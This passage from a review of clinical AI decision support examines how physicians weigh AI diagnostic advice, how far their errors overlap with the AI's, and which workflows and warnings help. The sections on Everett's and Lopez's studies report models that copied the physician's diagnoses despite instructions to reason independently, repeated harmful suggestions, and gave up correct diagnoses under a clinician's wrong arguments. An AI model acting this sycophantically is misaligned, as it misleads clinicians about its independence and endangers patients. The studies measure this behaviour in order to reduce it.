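Researchers often measure this reliance as the weight of advice:

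weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach's team used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own. Giving equal weight to two estimates is sensible when they are independent and equally good. It becomes harmful when pathologists give bad advice the same weight as good advice. The study may overstate how many reversals the AI caused, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change a right answer without any advice.

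The finding suggests that protected time might reduce the size of errors staff make in a busy department, even if it doesn't stop them from being misled. This modestly supports pausing over AI advice, though estimating cell percentages is very different from working out why a patient is breathless.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing, which Croskerry proposed for doctors' own first impressions, has a counterpart for AI advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people recruited online to change the ingredients of meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The screen forced some of them to think in one of three ways:

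- They had to click to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice before the suggestion appeared.
- They had to wait half a minute for it.

These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received only the advice and an explanation. They also liked the system less, and the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Hospital staff might therefore resent the most effective design, and those who don't enjoy effortful thinking might benefit least, even though they need the help most.

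None of Buçinca's participants was diagnosing a patient, and there has been little clinical testing since. Qazi's physicians had to choose whether to consult ChatGPT, much like the participants who had to click, and the planted errors still misled them. Two other trials tested related ideas. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, studied workflows relevant to who gives an opinion first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial by Qazi's group, put a reliability signal beside each answer.

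No published trial has tested a diagnostic time-out against wrong AI advice. Recommending one for this purpose means extrapolating from human diagnosis, where the evidence for time-outs is weak. The most similar intervention with a randomised test, the SLOW tool, did not improve doctors' accuracy. A time-out might work better on an AI's errors than on a doctor's own, since people may find it easier to criticise a conclusion they didn't reach themselves.

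### Errors the AI makes by itself

Wrong AI advice appears to do less harm when researchers don't alter the AI's output. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists judge 658 lung tissue cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI's output was wrong in 2.3% of readings, and adopting the wrong output harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 0.2% of readings, or about one in eleven of the wrong outputs based on these rounded figures.

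The pathologists had an easier task than Qazi's physicians because they were specialists working in their own field, chose between a few fixed categories, and could look at the slide. Their low rate is encouraging for that kind of work, but it gives little reason to expect the same from an emergency doctor reading a chatbot's account of a rare disease.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to that situation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, a separate AI listened in and showed the doctor a changing list of likely diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced the list but the doctor couldn't see it. The doctors were allowed no other aids. Seeing the AI's list raised the share of consultations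 with the correct diagnosis in the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%, after adjustment.

The hidden list is the most valuable part of the design. It shows how often doctors would have made the same mistake as the AI anyway:

| | AI's list visible | AI's list hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

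The second row assumes that the AI was right in every consultation that the researchers did not class as wrong. In the first column, doctors who saw wrong advice agreed with it in 57% of cases, but doctors who never saw it agreed with it in 40%, so the advice itself probably accounts for only about 17 of those 57 percentage points. The adjusted interval for that difference ran from −3 to 37 points, so even this effect is uncertain.

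Comparing the rows shows that seeing the AI's list raised agreement by about 17 points when the AI was wrong and 18 points when it was right. If that holds up in larger studies, the doctors gave the AI about the same weight whether it was right or wrong, and benefited overall only because it was right more often. In two of the groups in Spitzer's study, radiologists followed about 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. That gap doesn't necessarily show good judgment about the AI's advice, because radiologists working alone would also have agreed with the right answers more often.

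The Spanish study used deliberately difficult cases, and the AI was wrong in more than a third of them. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the AI than without it, though this was an exploratory result. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Only one of these studies involved real patients, and it is the least informative about wrong advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. PreA interviewed patients before their appointment and sent the specialist a report that included possible diagnoses. Consultations with PreA were 28.7% shorter. To check whether specialists were copying the reports, the researchers used software to try to distinguish the clinical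 notes of specialists who received them from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than guessing.

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content. It suggests that they weren't pasting in whole reports, but a specialist could accept a wrong diagnosis from one report in fifty without leaving a pattern the software could detect. The researchers did not count how many reports were wrong or examine what happened to those patients. Specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report and left many of the relevant notes blank.

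### How often the AI is wrong

Much of the contrast between planted and natural errors comes from how often they occur. Half of the advice to Qazi's treatment group was flawed, as were 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set. If each flawed answer lowers the score on that case by 28 points, a 50% error rate lowers the average score by 14 points. At the lung study's 2.3% error rate, the same effect would lower the average by about 0.6 points, which the benefit of the correct advice would easily outweigh.

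Jabbour's figures show where the balance might tip. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If a share s of patients triggers the bias, the AI does no net good once

s × 11.3 = (1 − s) × 2.9

which gives s ≈ 20%. An AI that goes wrong in this way for one patient in ten would still help clinicians on average. The patients it harmed would have something in common, such as their age, so an average could hide a serious injustice.

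A hospital therefore can't use planted-error trials to estimate how much harm to expect. The trials are better at showing how people respond to an error, but the high error rate affects that too, and it is hard to say in which direction. A physician who spots a blunder in the second vignette will probably read the next four more sceptically, while a doctor whose assistant has been right 200 times in a row has good reason to stop checking, so these trials might understate how trusting doctors are. But people may also try less hard when their mistakes can't harm a patient.

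Planted errors also differ from an AI's own errors. Researchers take a case that the AI can solve and plant a mistake that a competent doctor should notice. An AI's own errors tend to fall on unusual or badly described cases, which are likely to be hard for the doctor too. Doctors who catch 60% of planted errors might therefore catch a much smaller share of natural ones. In the Spanish consultations, doctors agreed with the hidden AI's mistakes 40% of the time, which suggests that many natural errors occur in cases that doctors also find hard.

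### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would avoid putting patients at risk by using records of past cases in which surgery, biopsy or follow-up later established the true diagnosis. Researchers would run a current AI assistant on the records and leave its answers unaltered. Doctors would work through the cases during their normal shifts over several weeks, so that they had time to come to trust or distrust the assistant based on its answers.

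The researchers would randomly assign doctors to five groups: no AI, AI alone, AI with general training on its failures, AI with teaching about a particular set of diseases, and AI with a time-out before each final answer. The group without AI would show how many errors doctors make on their own, and the group with AI alone would provide the untrained comparison that Qazi's trial lacked. Some doctors in every AI group could also see explanations.

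Such a trial would have to be large, because natural errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that doctors correct, each group must see about 95 wrong answers. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, that takes 1,900 cases per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% in the share of right answers that doctors wrongly reject takes about 2,200 right answers, or about 2,300 cases. At 20 cases per doctor, each group needs about 115 doctors, or 575 in all. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. Jabbour's team recruited 457 clinicians, so a trial of this size is ambitious but feasible.

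Both counts are essential. If general training or a time-out helped doctors correct a larger share of errors without rejecting more right answers, Croskerry's approach would have worked on AI errors, which it has so far failed to do on human errors. If only the disease teaching helped, as Norman would expect, hospitals should use their training hours to teach medicine instead of AI. If every remedy led doctors to reject right and wrong answers alike, the case for withdrawing review from the most accurate systems would be much stronger.

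## Do clinicians and AI systems make independent errors?

Second opinions work best when the readers' errors are independent. A clinician and an AI assistant may make some different errors but share others. A doctor at the end of a night shift may overlook an abnormal blood result out of tiredness, which doesn't affect a language model. A model may invent a symptom, but a doctor who has examined the patient would notice. However, language models learned much of their medicine from text that doctors wrote, so they might repeat doctors' mistakes, and some cases would mislead almost anyone, as the Spanish consultations suggested.

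The error overlap, or double-fault rate, is the share of cases that the clinician and the AI both get wrong. It can be high because the same cases are hard for both. It can also rise when one adopts the other's wrong answer, and a hospital can do more to prevent this than to make hard cases easier.

### Pooling the diagnoses of physicians and models

The largest comparison, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform behind Barnett's study of pooled diagnoses. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of diagnoses for these vignettes. The researchers gave the text of the same vignettes to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

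Software first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. The researchers then combined the lists by scoring each diagnosis by rank, as Barnett's team did, but also multiplied each source's points by a weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician a weight of 1. The physician lists heart failure and then a lung clot, and the model lists a lung clot and then pneumonia. The lung clot ranks first with 1/2 + 1.5 = 2 points, ahead of heart failure (1) and pneumonia (0.75).

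The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. When they scored answers as right or wrong, a member of a pair gained weight for being right when its partner was wrong, but not when both were right.

Adding a single physician improved the accuracy of every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding a model also helped physicians, and adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the result slightly.

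Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. Each model's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician missed the diagnosis, a model named it 31% to 51% of the time.

These figures show that the errors differ, but they also show that the errors aren't independent. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. The published ranges imply that the model with the fewest misses (34%) was the one whose misses physicians recovered 30% of the time, which leaves 70% that they missed too. The share of cases that both missed can be compared with what independence would predict:

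expected if independent: 0.34 × 0.49 ≈ 17%

observed: 0.34 × 0.70 ≈ 24%

A physician and the best model failed together about 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The physician still caught almost a third of the model's misses, enough to make pooling their judgments worthwhile, but would have caught half if the errors had been independent.

However, physicians and models often gave different wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician who were both wrong. Disagreement in open-ended diagnosis is therefore useful even when nobody is right, because it is a sign that the case needs more work. These results also suggest that a second language model is a poorer check on the first than a doctor is.

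The study probably overstates the benefit for a hospital today. Editors chose its cases for their educational value, and the researchers describe the improvement as a likely upper bound. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and adding a physician helped the best of them least, so the gain may be smaller with current models. As in most such studies, the physicians worked only from text.

A computer combined the answers, so no physician could be misled by a model or overrule it. The study is therefore good evidence of how much useful information the two sources contain together, but not of what a doctor would do with a model's list.

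### Cases that are hard for both

Mammograms provide evidence that clinicians and AI systems share blind spots. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women with breast cancer. Two radiologists had read each woman's previous mammogram as normal. Experts reviewed those mammograms and judged that in about a quarter of the women, the cancer had been visible and should have been acted on.

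The researchers then tested two AI models. The better one detected 83% of the cancers in this "missed" group and 90% of the others, while the second detected 80% and 87%. Both models also did worse when two expert radiologists disagreed about where the cancer was. For the better model, sensitivity fell from 95.5% when the experts' markings matched almost perfectly to 90.8% when they matched poorly.

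This is clear evidence that humans and AI struggle with some of the same cases, but the overlap is far from complete. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding AI to two human readers could identify over 82% of the cancers they now overlook, which seems too optimistic. The models did about as well on cancers that the experts couldn't see on the earlier mammogram even with hindsight. This suggests the models were reading the later images, when the cancers were easier to see. If so, the 82% figure is weak evidence of what AI would have found at the earlier visit.

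*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which used AI as the first reader of mammograms, found much more overlap. The human second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. The AI had marked the other 13, but the human readers dismissed the marks. The second readers could see the AI's marks, so some may have searched less carefully where there were none. We therefore can't tell from these counts how much of the overlap came from hard cases and how much came from seeing the AI's opinion.

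Doctors also make some of the same errors as each other. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Shared errors therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain. A hospital deciding whether to use AI as a second reader should compare how often the AI and a second doctor each repeat the first doctor's errors, since neither will be fully independent of the first doctor.

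Clinicians and AI may differ most on rare diseases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that AI help improved physicians' accuracy most for diseases affecting fewer than one person in 100,000, where they had done worst alone. A model's training data probably covers such diseases, even if a doctor has never seen one. But physicians in the study sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

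### AI-first and AI-second workflows

The order in which people see each other's opinions can create shared errors. Everett and colleagues tested two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all internists, using the six vignettes from Goh's GPT-4 trial and a similar scoring scheme. They gave a version of GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

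The system also produced a table showing where the two opinions agreed, where they differed, and the points for and against each diagnosis. Physicians could then discuss the case with the system.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the AI-second group's score on their own first answers, before they saw the AI's. Their improvement of about 7 points therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. Reflection has shown modest benefits, so that gain is probably small, but the trial can't measure it. A third group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how large it was.

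The difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not statistically significant, but the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient. In the AI-second group, the score for these parts rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

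When an AI is more accurate than the doctors using it, anything that makes them follow it more closely will tend to raise their average score. They may also adopt more of its mistakes, which is the anchoring risk that most people worry about. The trial did not report how often that happened, so it does not establish that doctors should look at the AI's answer first.

The trial also revealed the opposite risk, that the AI would anchor on the clinician. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case on its own before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts made them suspect that it wasn't doing so, so they checked 58 cases, half from the AI-first group and half from the AI-second group. In 48% of the AI-second cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the researchers compared lists from the AI-first group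 with physicians' answers that the model had never seen, only 3% contained all three.

That is 14 of 29 cases compared with one of 29. The cases came from only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers decided to make this comparison only after the trial, but the difference is very large. A physician who sees all three of their own diagnoses come back from the AI will naturally feel more confident, although the model may only be repeating what it was told.

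This also changes how the trial's comparison of the two workflows should be interpreted. The trial compared AI-first with a version of AI-second in which the model had already read the physician's opinion. It assigned nobody to the more obvious arrangement, in which the physician and the model answer without seeing each other's views and then compare answers.

### What clinician input does to the model

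Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this problem on a much larger scale. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models, some with several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 settings. Each setting answered every case 20 times under three conditions:

- **Alone.** The model saw only the case.
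- **With expert input.** It also saw a list of diagnoses that included the right one, together with sensible next steps.
- **With misleading input.** The right diagnosis was missing from the list, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

In both conditions with clinician input, the instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

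Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 settings, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with a significant fall in 14 settings. The gain is less useful than its size suggests. The expert list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying from the list, and a doctor who has already thought of that diagnosis has less need of a model that repeats it. The loss affects doctors who haven't thought of the correct diagnosis and so need a second opinion.

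Models also varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost about 10 points without extended reasoning, but only 2 to 4 at its higher reasoning settings. Newer models may therefore be harder to mislead, though more reasoning did not consistently help in the Claude and Gemini families.

The researchers also repeated the comparison from Everett's trial, using real physicians' answers and GPT-4o. The model's list contained at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when the model worked alone, and in 79.4% when it had first seen those diagnoses. The original finding, which came from 58 cases, is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

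### Repeating harmful suggestions

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that clinicians had judged potentially harmful. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps each model repeated. The table shows averages across all 21 settings:

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
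| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

The middle column's alarming figures overstate what a doctor would usually see, because a doctor normally asks once and the column counts a step as repeated even if it appears in only one run out of 20. Models would also have suggested some of these steps without seeing the clinician's suggestions. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, but showing it the clinician's suggestions hardly increased its overlap with the harmful steps. In that case, some of the model's own bad suggestions seem to have matched those of the imagined inexperienced doctor.

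The last column shows what a simple filter could achieve. A hospital could run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This would remove most of the harmful suggestions, because they tend to appear in only some of a model's answers. The researchers also applied the filter to the experts' helpful steps, and it kept 73% of them and discarded about 21%. Losing one in five helpful steps is a real drawback, particularly if a discarded step was the test that would have revealed the disease.

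Stating uncertainty had fewer drawbacks. The researchers tested three approaches on three models: adding a sentence to the clinician's input saying that the clinician wasn't confident in their reasoning, adding a system instruction describing the user as inexperienced, and doing both. With GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode, misleading input had cut the share of answers containing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three approaches closed that gap. None of them removed the benefit of expert input.

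The approaches also cut the share of moderately harmful steps that models repeated in most runs from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and GPT-5 repeated some of these steps about as often as before. Adding a sentence to the prompt is therefore a poor safeguard against the most dangerous suggestions.

It also depends on doctors admitting doubt, and doctors who are confidently wrong will not do so. Software could solve this by automatically adding the sentence to every question. This seems worth trying because expert input stayed useful when the sentence was present, but nobody has tested it with doctors in practice.

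### Models that give in and models that don't

Doctors can also argue with an AI after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues simulated this by choosing cases where the model's list of diagnoses included the right one, then asking the model to pick one from the list. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

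| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3 without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A doctor who persuades GPT-4o learns almost nothing about whether the doctor's diagnosis is right, because the model accepts good and bad arguments alike. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely changes its answer, but it is about four times as likely to do so when the doctor is right, so its agreement is stronger evidence. However, it often keeps a wrong diagnosis after a doctor makes a good argument against it, which could mislead a doctor who treats this persistence as a sign that the diagnosis is correct.

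Models that are easily persuaded and models that resist persuasion are both unreliable partners for discussion. The researchers suggest getting an answer from the first type before sharing the clinician's opinion, and treating the second type as a separate second opinion. Getting the model's answer first is sensible for both types, because the first message can also influence a model that resists persuasion.

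### An audit of error overlap

A hospital can't tell from published studies how much its own doctors' errors overlap with those of the assistant it plans to buy. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that the hospital measure this overlap before using the system. Clinicians first record a diagnosis without AI. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers compare both answers with a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.

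Every case falls into one of four cells. Here they are with the figures from a worked example that the researchers invented, for 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 (shared success) | 60 (the AI could mislead the clinician) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 (the AI could rescue the clinician) | 15 (shared error) |

The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases, or 9.5%, and the AI in 75, or 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

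0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases

or about seven in 1,000. The observed rate is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two AI systems with the same accuracy could look identical in a sales brochure and still have very different numbers in the bottom row.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a system whose double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. That would be very hard to satisfy. Suppose half of the patients are easy to diagnose and half are hard. Clinicians are wrong in 1% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and the AI in 1% and 14%, which gives the same overall error rates as in the example. Even if their errors were completely independent within each half, both would be wrong in

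(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.14) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3% of cases

Even without shared bias, this is almost 1.8 times the expected rate. The researchers recognise that difficult cases cause this problem and recommend analysing the results by case type. But hospitals rarely know in advance which cases are hard, and smaller groups make the estimates less certain.

The threshold could also lead a hospital to reject a useful system. In the worked example, the AI was right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong. With independent errors, it would have been right in about 88. A hospital that rejected the system over that difference of eight would give up the chance to help the 80. It seems better to base the decision on how many clinician errors the AI could correct and how much harm its own errors could cause than on how far the errors are from independent.

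Sample size is the other obstacle. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 cases if about 1% involve serious harm, which would give only about ten such events. That is far too few cases to test the overlap threshold. For the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit, a clinician and an AI system could share no more than two errors in 1,000 cases, although independence predicts seven. A pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. Reviewing 20,000 cases at ten minutes each would take experts more than 3,300 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat at least some of that work after each major software update.

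According to Amoei and colleagues, nobody has yet published this four-cell breakdown for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on cases from the hospital deploying the model. A group of hospitals using the same assistant could share the work, though each would learn less about its own doctors. Even an audit too small to test for independence could show whether the AI and the clinicians miss the same dangerous disease.

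### Separate answers and a third judge

All of this supports keeping the two opinions separate until both are recorded. The clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the AI receives the findings without the clinician's diagnosis. If the two diagnoses differ, the case goes to another clinician who hasn't seen either one.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared a version of this workflow with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used over 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. In their version, the answer stands if the human and the AI agree, and a second human breaks the tie if they don't. The researchers simulated this by combining answers that people had given without AI. Their version was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets,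 by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

The gain came from how each method handled disagreement between the person and the AI. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, people who saw the advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tiebreaker workflow did better overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

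That 47% is the strongest evidence here of shared blind spots. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they made the same mistake without deferring to it, in tasks that mostly offered two possible answers. This workflow is better than advice on average, but worse in the cases that matter most to someone worried mainly about confident AI errors.

The figures from the audit example show how much depends on the third judge. If the tiebreaker performed as in Berger's datasets, the errors left in 1,000 cases would be:

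- 23 of the 80 cases in which only the clinician was wrong
- 32 of the 60 cases in which only the AI was wrong
- all 15 shared errors

That makes 70 errors, compared with 95 for the clinician alone and 75 for the AI alone. A tiebreaker who was right in 80% of disagreements would leave 43. Hospitals should therefore have their best diagnosticians break ties. Berger and colleagues found that a strong tiebreaker made the workflow much more accurate, while a weak one made it less accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

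Experts are scarce, but they would see only the disagreements, which made up 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the same approach needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a vote among three people. The paper also shows mathematically that combining opinions can't be more accurate than the better of the human majority and the AI when all their errors are strongly correlated.

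Disagreement is harder to define in real diagnosis than in a choice between two answers, because a clinician and a model may list the same diseases in a different order. Hospitals would also have to keep the clinician's opinion out of the text the model reads, which is difficult because medical notes mix findings with conclusions. The simplest way might be to run the model automatically on the nurse's notes, vital signs and test results, and hide its answer until the doctor has recorded one.

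When the clinician and the AI independently give the same wrong diagnosis, nobody calls the third judge, so this workflow does not catch the error. A hospital would need another trigger for reopening the case, such as the patient not responding to treatment.

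## Can clinicians learn when to doubt the AI?

When a clinician and an AI answer separately and disagree, somebody has to decide which answer to believe. Optimists about human oversight expect doctors to get better at this with practice, as they learn which colleague to ask about an unusual ECG. Sceptics reply that a good assistant makes few mistakes, and doctors find out about too few of them to learn when to expect one. If the sceptics are right, the software would have to flag the answers most likely to be wrong.

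### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians unusually good conditions for discovering that an AI was wrong. They recruited 241 physicians online for two experiments and analysed the results of the 223 who passed attention checks. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

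Recovery rates did not depend on the patient's label. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
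|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the label, and on average they still believed it after 60 patients. But the feedback in the first experiment was less clear than it looks, because following the label made it seem correct. The "highly sensitive" patients got an effective drug more often, so about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the others, and a physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right.

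To test the label, a physician had to compare recovery rates among only the patients who received the drug, typically 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the difference in recovery rates extends about 28 points either way. One physician's data therefore couldn't rule out the 18.5-point difference that physicians reported on average, and a physician who trusted the AI at the start had some reason to keep believing in a modest difference.

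The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which leaves little room for any drug to help. Yet the physicians rated the drug at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the other group. Perhaps some misread the scale and reported how many treated patients got better, since the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments. But that wouldn't explain why they rated the drug lower for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

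The feedback could have taught physicians to ignore this AI altogether, but not to recognise its mistakes, because they knew nothing about any patient except the label. Doctors using an assistant that is usually right have to learn where it tends to fail instead. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the AI could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease and nobody has said whether the system is validated. The problem may not be specific to AI, because in the group's earlier study members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

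Asking doctors whether they trust the AI may not reveal who relies on it too much. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes toward AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability predicted how closely they followed the label.

### How rarely an error comes to light

Ordinary practice is a much worse teacher than these experiments. Suppose a clinician handles 100 cases a week with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, and later learns the outcome in 30% of cases:

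100 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 revealed errors a week

The AI makes two errors a week, but in more than half of all weeks the clinician learns of none. For every error the clinician learns of, they also learn of 49 cases in which the AI was right. Even the average of 0.6 discovered errors a week may be too high, because misdiagnosed patients often go elsewhere for care. The clinician will spot some errors immediately, but those are the ones doctors least need to learn about.

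Learning a pattern takes longer still. Imagine that a tenth of the patients are over 80 and that the AI is wrong for 10% of them, but for only about 1% of everyone else. Each group then produces about one error a week, and the clinician finds out about 30% of them. After three months, the clinician knows of about four errors in each group. Those eight cases don't show that the AI is nine times as likely to be wrong about an older patient. The clinician would also need to know how many patients in each group the AI got right, and few people keep that count in their heads.

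As assistants improve, doctors get less practice at catching the assistants' mistakes, which makes it harder to learn when to doubt the AI. In the Spanish simulated consultations, the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. At that rate, the same clinician would learn of about 11 errors a week.

A software update can also make what doctors have learned about an AI's errors out of date. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the new model's "hallucination rate", a measure of how often it guesses when it lacks the answer, was 38 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor who had learned to distrust the older model's answers on obscure facts would have been too suspicious of the newer one. An update might instead introduce errors in an area where doctors have stopped looking for them, which is more dangerous.

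Clinicians could learn faster if hospitals collected AI errors in advance. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests a library of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. A clinician could review thirty AI errors in an afternoon, whereas the clinician above would take nearly a year to learn of that many. After an update, the hospital could run the new model on the stored cases and choose a new set of errors.

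The experiments with the meaningless label suggest that such a library should include an explicit description of the pattern, with the rates for each type of patient, rather than leave doctors to infer it from individual cases. This kind of practice may work, since interns in the Rotterdam X-ray experiment improved after seeing several examples of each of a few conditions. But nobody has shown that a library makes doctors better at catching an AI's errors on new patients.

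### A traffic light on each answer

If a warning appeared beside each answer, doctors would not have to learn when to doubt the AI. Qazi's group, whose first trial had shown that AI-trained physicians follow planted errors, tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six vignettes, with the option of reading recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

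Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, with a numerical rating and a coloured light for the case at hand. The software produced the rating by asking three language models how confident they were in the recommendation and averaging their answers. According to the trial's registry entry, the colours meant:

- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
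- **Orange:** the average was above its usual accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that anything helps physicians deal with wrong AI advice, although the true gain could be very small.

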